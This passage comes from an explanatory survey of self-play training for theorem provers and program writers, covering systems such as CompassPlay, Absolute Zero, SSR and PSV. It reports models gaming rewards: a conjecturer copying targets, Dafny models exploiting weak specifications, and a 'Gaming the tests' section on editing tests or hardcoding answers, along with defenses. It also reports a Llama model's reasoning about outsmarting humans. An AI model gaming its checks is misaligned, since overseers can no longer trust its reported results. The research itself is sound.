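Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified proof of the new problem. The loss is high when the solver gives the proof a low probability, and a training step changes the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Let g_ref be the same gradient for a reference proof, which represents the skill that the solver should gain. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the loss on the reference proof by about

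η × (g · g_ref)

This product also grows when g is longer, even if its direction is no better. CompassPlay therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients as the reward:

reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

With two parameters and g_ref = (4, 3), a problem whose gradient is (3, 4) scores 24/25 = 0.96. Another problem could have the same success rate but a gradient of (3, −4), and it would score 0 because a small step on it would leave the reference loss almost unchanged.

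In the Lean experiments, the conjecturer saw a target that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof served as the reference. The conjecturer could therefore earn the reward by copying the target, because a copy has nearly the same proof and so its gradient points in nearly the same direction. By round 75, 96% of the problems eligible for the reward were close copies. An earlier check found that 77.5% were identical to the original except for the names of theorems and variables. SGS gives the conjecturer little reason to copy, because it shows the conjecturer only unsolved targets, and a copy of one usually remains unsolved and earns nothing.

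CompassPlay stopped the copying by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. If the statements share 12 of 20 distinct tokens, J is 0.6 and the reward falls by 60%, while an exact copy earns nothing. The share of close copies then stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. Rewarding novelty alone also prevented copying, but it led to fewer solved targets than a plain difficulty reward.

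CompassPlay used the same 3,323 targets as SGS. After 150 rounds, the version with the novelty factor had solved 2,031 of them, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. The novelty version reached 2,010 after 93 rounds and 2,787 GPU-hours, 40% less than the 4,652 GPU-hours the difficulty reward needed. Each method had only one run, and a final gap of 21 targets could easily come from chance. The saving in computation looks more promising, but confirming it would also take repeated runs.

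A separate test on Python programs used a fixed set of 32 human-written maths problems as the reference. The conjecturer never saw these problems, so it could not copy them. Over three runs of each method, CompassPlay averaged 1.5 percentage points more than a difficulty reward on coding tests and 2.7 points more on maths tests.

### A theory of unlimited growth

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when self-play would let a prover learn ever more theorems. They picture all theorems as points in a graph and link two theorems when every prover of a given type would have similar success on both. The conjecturer moves at random from a known theorem to one of its neighbours. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

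1. The system starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. Training on theorems with known proofs produces a prover that succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small fraction ε of them.
3. A prover's success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The conjecturer can find all the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite, and every finite group of theorems has enough links to theorems outside it.

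The first four assumptions make each round work. If p is 0.5, the prover succeeds at least half the time on nearly all of its current theorems, and so at least a quarter of the time on their neighbours. Twenty attempts at such a neighbour produce a proof with probability at least 1 − 0.75^20, or about 99.7%. The prover then trains on the newly proved theorems, and the next round starts from them.

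The fifth assumption makes the number of theorems grow exponentially. In the simplest case, it requires that for any finite group of theorems, the sum of its members' link counts is at most a constant κ times the number of links leading out of the group. An endlessly branching tree with three links at every point satisfies this with κ = 3, because any finite part of it has many links leading out. An endless straight line fails the condition because a stretch of a thousand points has only two links to the outside, and each round of exploration can add at most two new points.

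Under these assumptions, Chen and Li prove that with high probability the number of theorems the prover can prove after t rounds is at least

constant × ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

This lower bound grows only if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). If κ is 2 and the prover fails to learn 5% of its training theorems, the bound rises by about 18% per round, or about 3,700-fold over 50 rounds. If κ is 10, ε must be below 0.5% for the bound to grow, so a 5% failure rate is too high.

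The assumption of a starting supply of proofs is easy to accept, because Mathlib already provides one. The second assumption is harder to accept because, although it is reasonable for any one set of theorems, the argument needs it to hold in every round. A model of fixed size would have to keep learning all but the same small proportion of the theorems each time, however numerous and complicated they became.

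The third and fifth assumptions are in tension. A stricter rule for links keeps neighbours closer in difficulty, but it leaves fewer links and so makes a well-connected graph less likely. Nobody has measured whether real mathematics can satisfy both assumptions, or whether a conjecturer could find the right neighbours efficiently.

Chen and Li's example for the third and fourth assumptions shows why the fifth matters. A discrete logarithm problem gives a number g and a result h, and asks for the exponent z that makes g^z equal to h in a finite system of arithmetic. Multiplying h by g raises the answer by 1, so each problem has two neighbours that are easy to find and almost equally hard. The graph of these problems is a finite ring, which doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption. A prover that starts from one solved problem can therefore add at most two per round. Cryptographers use systems with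 so many exponents that the prover would never cover more than a tiny part of the ring.

Even exponential growth could consist of trivial results, such as ever longer sums. Chen and Li recognise this and note that Minimo, which starts from axioms alone, also tended to write longer conjectures instead of deeper ones. They therefore propose a measure of diversity that counts every theorem within a few links of one that the prover knows. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over two clusters has more new theorems within reach than the one whose theorems all lie in the same cluster.

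They also design a conjecturer that prefers neighbours leading to different parts of the graph. Suppose an idealised graph has clusters of 1,000 theorems, where each theorem links to all the others in its cluster and to one in each of five other clusters. A purely random conjecturer leaves its cluster in about 0.5% of steps, and theirs in roughly 83%. They prove that their conjecturer explores faster on a special class of such graphs, but they haven't shown this for real theorems.

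The framework also leaves out two things that practical systems do. Unlike the conjecturers in STP and SGS, its own doesn't adapt to the current solver. The conjecturer starts from a single theorem each time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to conjecture that X implies Z.

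## Program writers that learn from running their own code

The same loop works with programs. For a task such as sorting a list, a computer runs each candidate program on some inputs, and the model trains on the programs that give the right answers. Models have already trained on a lot of ordinary code before this loop starts, because the web contains far more of it than of formal proofs. Running a program can also measure its speed, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses scores of this kind to improve algorithms.

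### What three tests can miss

Unlike a proof, a test covers only the input that somebody chose. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with three tests for a sorting function. Here is an invented function that passes all three:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    if numbers and numbers[0] > numbers[-1]:
        return numbers[::-1]
    return numbers

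assert sort([1, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]
assert sort([]) == []
assert sort([3, 2, 2, 1]) == [1, 2, 2, 3]
```

The function reverses the list if the first number is larger than the last and otherwise returns it unchanged, so it leaves [1, 3, 2] unsorted. Its output is correct only when the numbers are already in rising or falling order, which for ten different numbers means 2 of the 3,628,800 possible orders.

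In a training loop, such a function does more harm than a single wrong answer. Suppose two out of 100 attempts really sort the list and six use the reversal trick. All eight pass, so three quarters of the accepted examples use the trick, and the next version of the model will probably use it more often. Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof that one of those six programs sorts every list.

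### A growing library and home-made puzzles

Two early systems learned from programs they had found themselves. Ellis and colleagues (2021) built DreamCoder, which started with a few basic operations and a set of tasks written by people. It alternated between three activities:

1. It searched for short programs that solved the tasks, with a neural network suggesting which operations to try.
2. It looked for pieces of code that recurred in the solutions and added them to its library as new operations.
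3. It trained the network on the solved tasks and on made-up tasks, which it produced by running random programs from the library.

On list problems, DreamCoder learned an operation that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by calling this last operation for each n in turn. The same program written in only the original operations would have been far too long for the search to find. Stored subroutines also save time in Levin search by making programs shorter. But people still chose the tasks, and DreamCoder learned a separate library for each kind of task.

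Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2023), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, had language models write the problems too. Each problem was a puzzle in the form of a short Python function, and solving it meant finding an input that makes the function return True:

```python
def puzzle(s):
    return len(s) == 5 and s.count("a") == 3
```

One answer is "aaabb". The models wrote puzzles and solutions, the Python interpreter discarded every pair that failed, and the researchers trained the models on the rest. This more than doubled the models' accuracy on test puzzles. The format avoids the trouble with the sorting tests because the function fully defines the problem, and any input that makes it return True is correct. A puzzle may still be trivial or pointless. Thibault Gauthier and Josef Urban ran a program-search loop without a pretrained language model.

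### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both propose and solve programming tasks, without a dataset of problems or answers from people. The only example they supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged, and they report that the model could have started without it.

Every task uses a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The model sees some of these and has to work out the rest. Take a program that removes repeated numbers from a list and sorts what remains:

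| Task type | What the solver sees | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [3, 1, 3] | The output, [1, 3] |
| Abduction | The program and the output [1, 3] | An input that gives this output, such as [3, 1] |
| Induction | Several pairs of inputs and outputs, with a short description | A program that fits them |

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input. Python runs the program to get the output, so the correct answer doesn't have to come from the model. The training code rejects a program that crashes, returns nothing or uses certain risky software packages. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, since a program that depends on chance has no single right answer. This check can miss a program whose output varies only occasionally.

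Python checks the answers as well. For deduction, it compares the predicted output with the real one. For abduction, it runs the program on the proposed input and accepts any input that gives the required output. For induction, the solver sees only half of the pairs, and its program has to work on the others too. This discourages programs that merely list the visible inputs and their outputs in a chain of "if" statements.

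The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's average success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Self-Guided Self-Play later used nearly the same proposer reward for theorems. Badly formatted responses receive a penalty, and a single reinforcement-learning update trains the model in both roles.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematical benchmarks, none of which they used for training. The table gives average percentage scores before and after training.

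| Starting model | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

The mathematical gains are surprising because the training consisted entirely of tasks about Python programs. Other models trained by reinforcement learning on human-made coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4% overall, 1.8 points more than the best earlier model of its size, even though that model had trained on 57,000 problems.

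Some of the gain in mathematics may come from the model learning to use ability it already had, by working through a problem and finishing with a clear answer. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower in mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the starting scores understate the models' ability. Absolute Zero raised the plain version of Qwen2.5-7B from 27.5% to 38.4%, only slightly above the 37.0% scored by the instruction-tuned version, which its developers had trained to follow requests. Direct practice was also still better for mathematics alone. A model that started from the same 7-billion-parameter coder and trained on 484,000 curated problems reached 45.8%, though its coding score fell to 37.2%.

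The result also depends heavily on the starting model. Llama gained 3.4 points in mathematics from self-play and 3.8 from ordinary training on curated mathematical problems. "Zero data" describes only the self-play stage, because all of these models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using the plain Qwen2.5-7B. The full method scored 38.4% in mathematics. The score was 32.0% when they used only deduction tasks, 33.1% when they stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks to differ from, and 36.0% when they rewarded only the solver. Variety in the tasks therefore seems to have helped more than training the proposer to aim at the right difficulty.

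The Llama version occasionally wrote disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" groups of "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The Python checks apply only to the answer, so they would not catch this.

### Breaking and repairing real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that a system like Absolute Zero has too little to learn from. A person with only a Python interpreter, they say, could master every detail of Python but would not learn the knowledge that programmers have built into real software. Their system, SSR, therefore trains on existing code repositories. It receives a working copy of the code and the other software it needs, but no descriptions of bugs and no instructions for running tests.

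One model acts as both bug injector and solver. As the injector, it explores the repository, works out how to run the tests, and introduces a bug. It also removes or weakens tests so that the remaining ones no longer reveal the bug. As the solver, it receives the removed tests as its task description and has to repair the code.

Suppose a calendar program has a test that checks that 29 February 2024 is a valid date. The injector deletes the code for leap years and this test. The solver receives the broken program and the deleted test, and has to write code that passes the test without breaking the others.

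Several checks make sure that the bug is real. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail on the broken code. Weakening the tests must hide some of those failures. If the injector changed several files, restoring each one alone must fix at least one failing test, which shows that every changed file contributes to the bug. When the solver fails, SSR can use the failed repair as a new bug, which gives the solver practice on the kinds of mistakes it makes.

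An invalid bug earns the injector −1. A valid bug that the solver always or never fixes earns −0.8. In between, if s is the share of successful repairs, the reward is

1 − 1.8 × s

A bug that the solver fixes in one of eight attempts earns 0.775, and one that it fixes half the time earns 0.1.

Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, although the solver saw no such descriptions during self-play. SSR also consistently outscored a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests from the same repositories. This is better evidence for self-play than the gain over the starting model, because both versions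 were trained with the same settings and software. But SSR's exercises still come from human work, because people wrote the repositories and most of the behaviour that the tests check.

How much the solver learned depended on how the injector made bugs. When Wei and colleagues just asked for a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned little. Removing larger pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with reversing old changes from the repository's history worked best. The solver did worse when trained on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs than when the injector kept making new ones.

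However, an injector that earned the same reward for every valid bug did nearly as well as one whose reward depended on difficulty. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate from a handful of attempts is too noisy to teach the model what makes a bug hard. Training the proposer in Absolute Zero also had only a small effect. Together, these results suggest that current systems gain mainly from a fresh supply of varied, checkable tasks.

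Most of a model's practice tasks can be useless for training if they are too hard or too easy for it. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a model four attempts at each of 63 injected bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 bugs, succeeded every time on 3, and had mixed results on 13. Reinforcement learning that compares attempts with their group average learns nothing from the other 50 bugs (79.4%).

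To address this, they add a teacher, a second model that doesn't change during training. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 hopeless bugs at least once. If the student fails all four attempts at a bug and the teacher succeeds in at least two, the student trains on the teacher's repairs. The student then tries again, and it trains by reinforcement learning on the bugs it now fixes in some attempts but not all, and less often than the teacher does. The injector earns a reward when its bug is useful at either stage.

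| Method | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| SSR, as rerun by Liang and colleagues | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| SSR with teacher demonstrations | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| Teacher | 38.5% | 42.1% |

SWE-growth started from only 101 real software problems. The student never trained on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, so its improvement there suggests some transfer to related tasks. The differences on SWE-bench Pro are small compared with the variation between evaluation runs, which had a standard deviation of about one point.

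SSR gained only 1.4 points in this rerun, compared with 7.8 in the original work. The rerun used a different starting model and scale of training, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that the gain can be much smaller in another setting. SWE-growth is also weaker evidence for bootstrapping than its scores suggest, because the student model learned partly from a stronger model and remained well below it.

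### Gaming the tests

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. A coding agent can do this by editing the tests, looking up the original code in the repository's history, or writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

SSR blocks the first two. It restores the test files to their original versions before scoring a repair, so edits to them don't affect the score, and it deletes the repository's history before the solver starts. Agents that edit their own scaffold need similar protection, since they may be able to change the code that scores them.

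Hidden tests address the third problem. A program that only recognises the visible inputs will probably fail on others, so Absolute Zero holds back half the input-output pairs in its induction tasks. The reversal function would almost certainly fail a hidden test with ten numbers in random order.

Rare errors are much harder to catch with random tests. If a program gives the wrong answer on a share q of inputs, it passes n random tests with probability (1 − q)^n. With an error rate of 1%, it passes 100 tests about 37% of the time. If it fails on one input in a million, it passes 10,000 tests about 99% of the time. Hidden tests also become less useful when they are reused over a long training run, because the program writer can learn a little from each reward about what passes.

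A formal specification goes further by stating what the program must do on every allowed input. For sorting a list of natural numbers, it could look like this in Lean:

```lean
∀ l : List Nat,
  (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort l).Perm l
```

The first condition requires that no number in the output be larger than a later one. The second requires that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input, including repeats. The reversal function fails the first condition. But if the author had left out the second, a function that always returns an empty list would meet the specification, and a prover could confirm that it does.

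In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Max Tan, a master's student at MIT, describes this kind of failure while training open models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a specification. The share of attempts that earned the verifier's reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work using the verifier's messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

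### Programs that come with proofs

Propose, Solve, Verify (PSV) runs the self-play loop with specifications instead of tests. It uses Verus, which checks Rust programs. The proposer writes a specification, and the solver writes a program and any extra statements Verus needs to complete the proof. These often include loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats.

PSV labels each existing specification easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the solver succeeds. It then prompts the proposer with a few labelled examples to write a new specification at a chosen level. The solver trains by expert iteration on at most one accepted program per specification.

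Wilf and colleagues chose expert iteration because Verus never accepts a program that breaks its specification but can reject a correct one when it fails to complete the proof. Expert iteration leaves such a program out of the training data, whereas a method that lowers the probability of failed attempts would teach the model to avoid it.

The model was small, with 3 billion parameters, and the main experiment took about 24 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The experiment started with 274 specifications, which other researchers had translated from Dafny. For the results in this table, the test problems were not used in training.

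| Method | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 10 attempts | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, which only prompts the model with examples | 6.5% | 24.6% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| Expert iteration on the first 274 specifications | 11.0% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 20.0% |
| PSV | 25.3% | 41.5% | 16.2% | 23.1% |

Inventing new specifications more than doubled the first-attempt score on MBPP. On HumanEval, with ten attempts, its advantage over expert iteration was only about 3 points, close to the measurement uncertainty. There, self-play mostly helped the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. Both tests are small, with 78 problems in MBPP and 85 functions in HumanEval.

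PSV gained more when it started from the specifications in the test set itself, without their solutions, and its first-attempt score on MBPP was then 36.8%. Wilf and colleagues report improvements of up to 9.6 times, but that figure compares PSV with expert iteration on MBPP alone, which scored 3.8% and did worse than no training. The improvement over AlphaVerus was about 5.7 times.

By October 2026 much stronger provers existed. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built EasyProver around Anthropic's model Fable 5 without training the model further. Its agents divide a proof into parts, pass them to other agents and test many proof steps at once. In one run, EasyProver settled all 189 tasks in the code benchmark VERINA and 597 of the 600 in another benchmark, NTP4VC. A task counts as settled if Lean accepts a proof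 of the statement or its negation.

Ganguly and colleagues then made harder tasks from ordinary programming exercises. A model wrote a solution in Rust, and the tool Aeneas translated it into Lean. The team kept the program only if it passed its tests and the two versions gave the same outputs. Of 2,356 exercises, 2,045 passed every stage. Another agent wrote statements about what each program does, and EasyProver had to prove the statements as written.

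EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%) when given 30 minutes for each. The rate was 66.7% for easy exercises and 37.6% for hard ones. Some of the unproved statements may be false, so the success rate on provable statements may be higher than 52.7%. Proofs about real programs involve details that a mathematician could ignore, such as whether a sum is too large for a 64-bit variable.

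Proofs of modest facts can also be long. One 67-line program sorts the numbers in even positions upwards and those in odd positions downwards. EasyProver wrote a 336-line proof that the program always finishes without an error and returns a list of the right length, but the proof doesn't show that the numbers are sorted. EasyProver couldn't even prove that a 66-line merge sort always finishes without an error.

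### The cost of saying what a program should do

Proving software correct has traditionally taken a great deal of work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes seL4, an operating system core that experts proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. The project took about 20 person-years and required more than 100,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of C code. The simplest specification alone took about 3,000 lines.

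Language models are reducing the work needed to write the proofs. He et al. trained small models on the steps of existing seL4 proofs and combined them with Isabelle's own search tools. Their system proved up to 77.6% of the benchmark theorems, whereas an earlier approach had proved only 88 of 1,077 (8.2%). Experts using the system wrote 71.1% less proof on average. But people had already written the theorem statements and the library of lemmas that those proofs use.

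Specifications are harder to automate because, as with translated theorems, no checker can verify that they are faithful. Tan gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a mathematics project in which a team of experts needed a month just to state the key theorem in Lean. The agent used by Ganguly and colleagues writes specifications with little effort, and a filter removes duplicates and empty claims. Some of the rest are much weaker than the intended behaviour, as with the sorting program. EasyProver proved 84.1% of the statements about special cases, such as empty inputs, but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts, which set out what a program requires and guarantees. Training data built from whatever gets proved would therefore contain more special cases than contracts, unless the engineers corrected for it.

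Nobody has yet shown the full loop working on code of this difficulty. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using their tasks as rewards for reinforcement learning but haven't tried it, and He and colleagues leave training on newly found proofs to future work.

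## Whether general ability comes before the prover

Absolute Zero, Self-Guided Self-Play and EasyProver all use language models that had learned from a huge amount of human writing before anyone connected them to a checker. A good result could therefore come from the loop or from what the model had already learned. To separate the two, some researchers run the loop on a system that has not been trained on any text. Others give a model trained in the loop and its base model many attempts each, and check whether the trained one still solves more problems.

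### Starting from axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a prover that starts with only axioms. The researchers gave a neural network with random parameters the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, and had it invent statements and look for their proofs.

A randomly initialized network would normally write nonsense, so Minimo lets it choose only symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. Even its first conjectures are therefore meaningful, though many are false or trivial. The same network then guides a tree search for a proof. Minimo rates a proved conjecture as harder when the network assigned its proof a lower probability, and it learns to write conjectures that are hard but still provable.

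Most early proof searches fail, so Minimo also learns from the statements they derive. Suppose the goal is to prove that a + 0 = 0 + a for every number a. The search may miss this goal but still derive 0 + 0 = 0. Minimo then relabels the steps that led there as a proof of 0 + 0 = 0 and trains on it. Szegedy had suggested the same technique for his translation system.

Minimo proved harder conjectures as it trained, and it got better at proving human-written theorems it had never seen. But it stayed with elementary statements. One likely reason is that it can use only the symbols in its axioms. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines of Lean because Mathlib already defines complex numbers, the zeta function and everything they depend on. Without such definitions, deep statements are usually very long, and a system that builds statements symbol by symbol will rarely produce one.

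### Starting from number sequences

Gauthier and Urban (2023) got further with programs in *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch*. They took their problems from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where people have collected several hundred thousand sequences such as 1, 2, 6, 24, 120. The task is to find a program that produces the listed numbers. The programming language has only the constants 0, 1 and 2, two variables, basic arithmetic, a conditional and a few kinds of loop. In simplified notation, the sequence above has this solution:

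loop(x × y, n, 1)

The loop starts with x = 1 and multiplies it by y as y runs from 1 to n. For n = 4 it gives 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

The system began with random programs, some of which happened to produce a sequence in the encyclopedia. It kept short solutions, trained a network on them, used the network to guide the next search, and repeated the cycle. It found programs for 27,987 sequences without using any human-written programs. In *Alien Coding* (2023), Gauthier, Olšák and Urban used a network that generates programs directly from a sequence, which raised the total to more than 78,000, a little over a fifth of the encyclopedia.

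A program may match every listed term of a sequence and still get later terms wrong. Gauthier and Urban therefore turned to proof in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch* (2025). They derived 16,197 problems from the encyclopedia, most of them hard for existing provers because they combine arithmetic with induction. Their network learned to suggest statements to prove by induction, and the conventional prover Z3 tried to use them to solve the problems. The loop solved 5,565 problems, whereas three conventional provers, given 60 seconds per problem, had solved 2,265 between them.

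These systems show that the loop can start from random behaviour, so it doesn't need general ability first. But they stopped far short of research mathematics. That may be because a system without human text lacks something essential, or because these were university projects with small budgets. No run of this kind appears to have used anything close to AlphaProof's computing power, so nobody knows where a much larger one would stop. The systems also relied on people to write the axioms, and on contributors to the encyclopedia for a huge collection of problems, from trivial to unsolved.

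### Sharpening or new ability

With pretrained models, the argument is about pass@k when k is large. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given many attempts.

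As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems. The trained model has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 of them and no chance of solving the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |

Training has made this model 15 times better on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve 40 problems that it could solve before. Yue and colleagues, some of whom also built Absolute Zero, found signs of both effects. The trained models' solutions already had a fairly high probability under their base models, and the range of problems the models could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six reinforcement-learning methods gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's solutions did let a model solve new problems, so the limit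 seems to apply to models that learn only from their own attempts.

Large values of k can make a base model look better than it is when the test checks only the final answer. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have about a 63% chance of including the right one. To address this, Yue and colleagues read through the reasoning on some of the hardest questions and also used programming tasks, where a lucky guess rarely passes the tests.

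Lean avoids this problem entirely because a guess can't pass as a proof. The results for provers also seem to favor training more. Earlier versions of AlphaProof's network couldn't match the final one even with far more search, and sampling more from the untrained model did worse than training with Self-Guided Self-Play.

Another limit of pass@k is that it is useful for comparing models only when k is a practical number of attempts. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually prove any statement that has a proof short enough for it to write. In that sense training never adds an ability, even if it raises the chance of a proof from one in a trillion to one in ten. But that increase means a problem that was not feasible to solve now takes about ten attempts.

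### The reply from longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

Long training runs tend to fail because the model's answers become less varied. A common remedy is to penalize the model for differing too much from a reference copy of itself, but the penalty eventually stops the model from improving. Liu and colleagues therefore periodically replaced the reference with a more recent copy, so the model could keep improving without changing too much at once.

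The trained model had a higher pass@k than the starting model across a wide range of k. It succeeded on some tasks where the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, especially on logic puzzles. On several mathematical tests, where the starting model was already strong, longer training barely raised or even lowered pass@k at large k, as Yue and colleagues had found.

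ProRL, though, started from a model already trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the same method would do for a model trained only on ordinary text.

### Rewards without information

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

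| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | About 29 points |
| A particular wrong answer | About 24 points |
| Answers picked at random | About 21 points |

Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random updates should cancel out on average. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%, so random updates favour whatever the model already does most often.

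This model often worked through a problem by writing Python code, without running it, and it got more answers right when it wrote code. Training favoured this habit, and the share of such answers rose from 65% to more than 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lack the habit, often gained nothing from the same rewards.

Part of the gain may come from test problems the models had already seen in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models the first part of each MATH-500 problem, and the models could often complete the text word for word. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have been trained on. Only accurate rewards consistently improved performance on these problems.

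So a rise in a benchmark score doesn't show that the checker taught the model anything. To show that, an experiment needs to compare the checker's rewards with useless ones, preferably on several families of models and on new problems. Absolute Zero's large gains in mathematics are also harder to interpret, because they came from Qwen models and the gains for Llama were much smaller.

### Where the dispute stands

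By 2026 experiments had shown that training sometimes adds ability, so the more useful question was when it does. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a simple case in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model several invented operations on strings of letters separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one operation to the result of another. The model could then combine operations in ways it had never seen and handle longer chains than any in its training. Training on written examples from the same data didn't produce this ability.

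In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining, using artificial problems so that they knew exactly what their models had been trained on. Reinforcement learning improved results with 128 attempts per problem only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. To apply a kind of reasoning in a new setting, the model needed at least a little exposure to that setting during pretraining.

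These experiments fit both sides' evidence fairly well. A loop can combine skills a model already has to do tasks it couldn't do before in any practical number of attempts, but the loop is poor at adding skills the model lacks entirely. If that holds at larger scale, the base model determines which skills the loop has to work with but doesn't limit what the loop can reach. Outsiders can't check this for the strongest models, because the companies that train them don't release the base models.

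### General models become the strongest provers

AlphaProof, a specialised prover, achieved a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In July 2025, OpenAI reported a gold-medal score from a more general experimental language model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model solved five of that year's six IMO problems and earned 35 of 42 points. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without access to Lean or any other tool. The OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and that the same reinforcement-learning system had trained the company's entry in a programming contest.

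OpenAI didn't explain where the reward for those proofs came from. A month earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that nobody could hire enough people to grade olympiad proofs for training. OpenAI may have used problems with short answers that a program can check, another model as a judge, or something else.

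In August 2026 OpenAI used its next major model, Astra, on open research problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company's announcement. The ten results included new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions and a proof that non-sofic groups exist, a central open question in group theory. The tokens used to find the solutions cost about $2,000, not counting the problems on which Astra failed. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and afterwards it translated each argument into Lean, so the proof assistant served as a final check on reasoning the model had already finished.

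### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

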